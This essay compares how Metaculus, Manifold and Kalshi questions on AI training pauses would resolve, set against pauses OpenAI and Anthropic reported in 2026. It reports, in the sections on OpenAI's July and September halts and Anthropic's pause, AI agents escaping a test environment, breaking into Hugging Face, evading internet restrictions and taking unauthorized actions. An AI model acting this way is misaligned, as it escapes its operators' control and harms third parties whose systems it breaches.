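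Metaculus question 21270, *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024), required only a public statement, made before 2026 by any of the three labs, that it was halting all training runs above some size for safety reasons. An unannounced pause would not count. An announced pause of any length would, even if it ended the next morning, according to the criteria in Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, a market on the same terms. The criteria also don't specify who chooses the size.

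Metaculus opened question 17104, *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement*, on 17 May 2023, during the six-month pause proposed in the letter. Forecasters had to predict whether at least three frontier labs would jointly commit before 2026 to constrain their AI's capabilities. On a companion question, they expected about six frontier labs to exist by then, so a commitment from half of them could have been enough. The labs could have met the headline condition by making a promise about future models while continuing every current training run.

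Kalshi, a real-money prediction market, has the broadest wording. Under the terms in Kalshi's *AIPAUSE*, a Yes contract pays $1 if OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind or xAI has "paused development or training on any model" or "any other AI research" for safety reasons. Read literally, that includes one team suspending one experiment for an afternoon. One trader, quoted in Longterm Wiki's saved copy of the market's page, *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market*, calls the question "so weird" because companies routinely pause development and delay releases over safety concerns.

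Kalshi's full terms and the short rules on the market's page also differ on which sources can settle the question. The full terms list the four companies' own releases and reporting in *The New York Times*, while the short rules list only the newspaper. A company announcement that the newspaper did not report would satisfy the full terms but perhaps not the short rules. Kalshi bars employees of the companies and the newspaper from trading, which is sensible because a lab could trigger a payout by publishing a statement.

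Manifold's market on US legal limits, which covered the letter's fallback demand and resolved No in January 2025, had the most detailed criteria. For a Yes, the government had to commit to limits through an executive order, a law or a binding agency regulation. The measure had to define a large training run by a specific threshold and set a start date, but not an end date. Although the criteria used the word "moratorium", a permit scheme would also have counted, and under such a scheme every run might still go ahead.

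A separate Manifold market, with a deadline at the end of 2026, requires a company to take some concrete action and cite safety as its primary reason. Delaying a product release is enough, although FLI had not asked for that.

| Question | Who must act | What has to happen | Reason required | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus 18736 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, judged separately | The lab pauses any of its models | It detects dangerous capabilities | End of 2024 |
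| Metaculus 21270 | Any one of the same three | It announces a pause of all training runs above a certain size | Safety | End of 2025 |
| Metaculus 17104 | Three or more frontier labs | They jointly commit to constrain their AI's capabilities | None in the headline | End of 2025 |
| Kalshi | Any one of the same three, or xAI | It pauses development or training of any model, or other AI research | Safety | End of 2026 |
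| Manifold, US limits | US government | It commits to legal limits on training runs above a defined size | None | End of 2024 |

### Forecasts before the pauses

The community prediction on question 21270 was 5% at one point in 2024, with 82 forecasters. It was 2.5% in 2025, with 85 forecasters, and 0.1% late that year, with 133. Much of this decline could have happened without any change of opinion, because less time remained for a pause. The question was open for 22 months. If the chance of a pause was 5% at the start and the monthly chance stayed constant, the remaining chance would have been 1 − 0.95^(12/22), or 2.8%, with a year to go, and about 0.6% in mid-October 2025. If the prediction had already reached 0.1% by then, forecasters had also come to think a pause less likely in any given month.

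Searches have not found Metaculus' official ruling on question 21270, but the answer was almost certainly No. Fortune described the pause OpenAI announced in August 2026 as the first time the company had halted any development over safety. Anthropic disclosed its own pause two weeks later, and *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) called Anthropic the second leading lab to do so.

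The parallel market on Manifold stood at 12% with 57 traders, apparently in late 2024, and at 4% with 59 traders in early 2025. Its terms were the same as on Metaculus, so the wording cannot explain why Manifold's figure was higher. Manifold's traders had less reason to correct a price that was too high, because betting on No meant tying up play money for about a year to make a small profit.

The prediction on question 17104, which asked about a joint statement, was 10% in 2025 and 0.5% near the deadline, after falling 2.3 percentage points in a week. Participants in the 2023 workshop had given a similar statement a 50% chance. Their question allowed one more year and accepted limits on deployment, but those differences seem too small to explain the whole gap.

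Kalshi's contract traded at 13% in early June 2026, according to Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*. That was about seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the incident that led to its first pause. Trading was light, totaling only $27,258 from December 2024 to February 2026.

### OpenAI's halts in July and August

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI published its fullest account of what it stopped after the break-in, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

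Immediately after the break-in, the company stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a restricted way of executing code "fairly quickly" and then decided, one workload at a time, what could resume. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with rewards for good results, on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller ones continued.

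News reports tend to treat the two measures as one pause. In *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Condon (2026) counted the September pause as OpenAI's second in three months and placed the first in July. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Altman said in late July, before OpenAI had announced any two-week pause, that the break-in had forced the company to pause its own training.

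These seem to have been two steps in a single episode. OpenAI describes them separately, with different scopes, but does not give dates for the two weeks. The two steps probably overlapped. A model has to run to learn by trial and error, so if its practice tasks involve executing code, the first measure would also have interrupted its training.

OpenAI had another reason for the slowdown besides the break-in. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model that had played no part in the break-in, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's safety policy required it to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards. Question 18736 had described a very similar event, a pause over detected dangerous capabilities, but its deadline had passed 19 months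 earlier.

Anthropic also paused some training, but disclosed it later. On 14 August it argued that its safeguards, if followed, made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 1 September it said that it had paused higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that most of that work had resumed by then. The pause probably included 14 August. Someone checking public statements in mid-August would have concluded that OpenAI had paused and Anthropic had not.

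### The September pause

On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past the company's restrictions on internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and "subsequently decided to pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Inference means running a trained model.

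Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). That count starts when the first run stopped, but Condon placed the wider decision on 25 September, so most of the affected work may have stopped for only about six days. OpenAI did not announce that it had resumed until 23 October, the date of KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Anyone relying on its announcements would have measured a four-week pause. FLI had asked for a pause that was "public and verifiable", and a question writer who cares about length needs both the start and the end to be public.

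The exact scope of OpenAI's pause is also unclear. The words "with tool-use" could apply to inference alone or to training and evaluation too. If they apply to all three, OpenAI could have continued training that did not involve tools, such as the early stage in which a model learns from text. KSL reported that the company had resumed "reinforcement learning training", which fits this narrower pause a little better.

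### The same pauses under three wordings

The table applies the letter, question 21270 and Kalshi's full terms to each pause.

| Pause | 2023 letter | Question 21270, ignoring its deadline | Kalshi contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July: models that could execute code or reach the internet | No | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August: two weeks of reinforcement learning | No | Probably No | Yes |
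| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October: most capable models | No | Probably Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, disclosed 1 September: higher-risk reinforcement learning | No | No | Yes |

All of these pauses fell far short of the letter's terms. FLI wanted every lab to stop for at least six months, but in each of these cases one company stopped part of its work, usually for no more than a few weeks. On 18 August a significant number of OpenAI's workloads were still on hold, but the company continued smaller-scale training.

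The August announcement is the hardest to judge under question 21270. OpenAI was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run and continuing with smaller ones. It had arguably paused every such run above a certain size, but any lab could meet that standard by postponing its single biggest run. OpenAI also did not say it had stopped other kinds of training, which may use as much computation. A sensible administrator would probably have required the lab to name a size, or at least to say that all its largest runs had stopped.

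The September pause fits the question better. "Most capable" doesn't specify a size, but a lab's most capable models usually come from its largest runs, and OpenAI said it was pausing all other training on them for a safety reason. The doubt about "with tool-use" is the main obstacle to a confident Yes. If the question had run for one more year, whether a forecast of 0.1% was nearly perfect or badly wrong would have depended on how its administrators read that phrase in OpenAI's report.

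Kalshi's contract is much easier to apply. Under its full terms, it should have paid out by 18 August, when OpenAI published an account of pausing training for safety. Searches have found no record of whether Kalshi has settled it. The short rules could justify a delay if nobody had found the required report in *The New York Times*.

### What the labs said they would do

The heads of the largest labs did not support the pause letter in 2023. By the summer of 2026, several labs had said publicly that they might need to slow down, though they wanted to do it together.

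In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its earlier commitment to pause training if its models outgrew its safeguards, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on. On 4 June, however, it became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios. It said that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. The mechanism would give labs a way to stop together, so coverage that called this a demand for a global pause overstated it. Anthropic did not promise to stop before such a mechanism existed.

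AI lab employees made a similar request on 28 July in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing frontier AI development if that became necessary. Mowshowitz reproduced the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and counted 1,224 signatures. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. In an early count, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

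Unlike FLI, which had asked the labs to stop and turned to governments as a fallback, the employees appealed directly to government and asked the labs for nothing. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, as saying that "they don't want a pause". The letter would not have satisfied question 17104 even before its deadline, because no lab committed to constrain anything. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers advanced AI likely to be catastrophic, thought the text played down the danger. Mowshowitz defended its vagueness as necessary to get so many senior people to sign.

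The labs' preferred word was now "pacing". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, explained it as giving a lab "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than a fixed delay. Altman had argued similarly in 2023 for safety standards instead of a fixed pause. OpenAI moved further in that direction during its September pause. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

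Such a condition makes more sense than six months chosen in advance, but outsiders will find it harder to check while each lab decides for itself when it has done enough. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the summer's pauses but told Nolan that the industry still needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". The US government showed little interest in providing this. In late September, President Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping of China to share information on AI dangers, then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".
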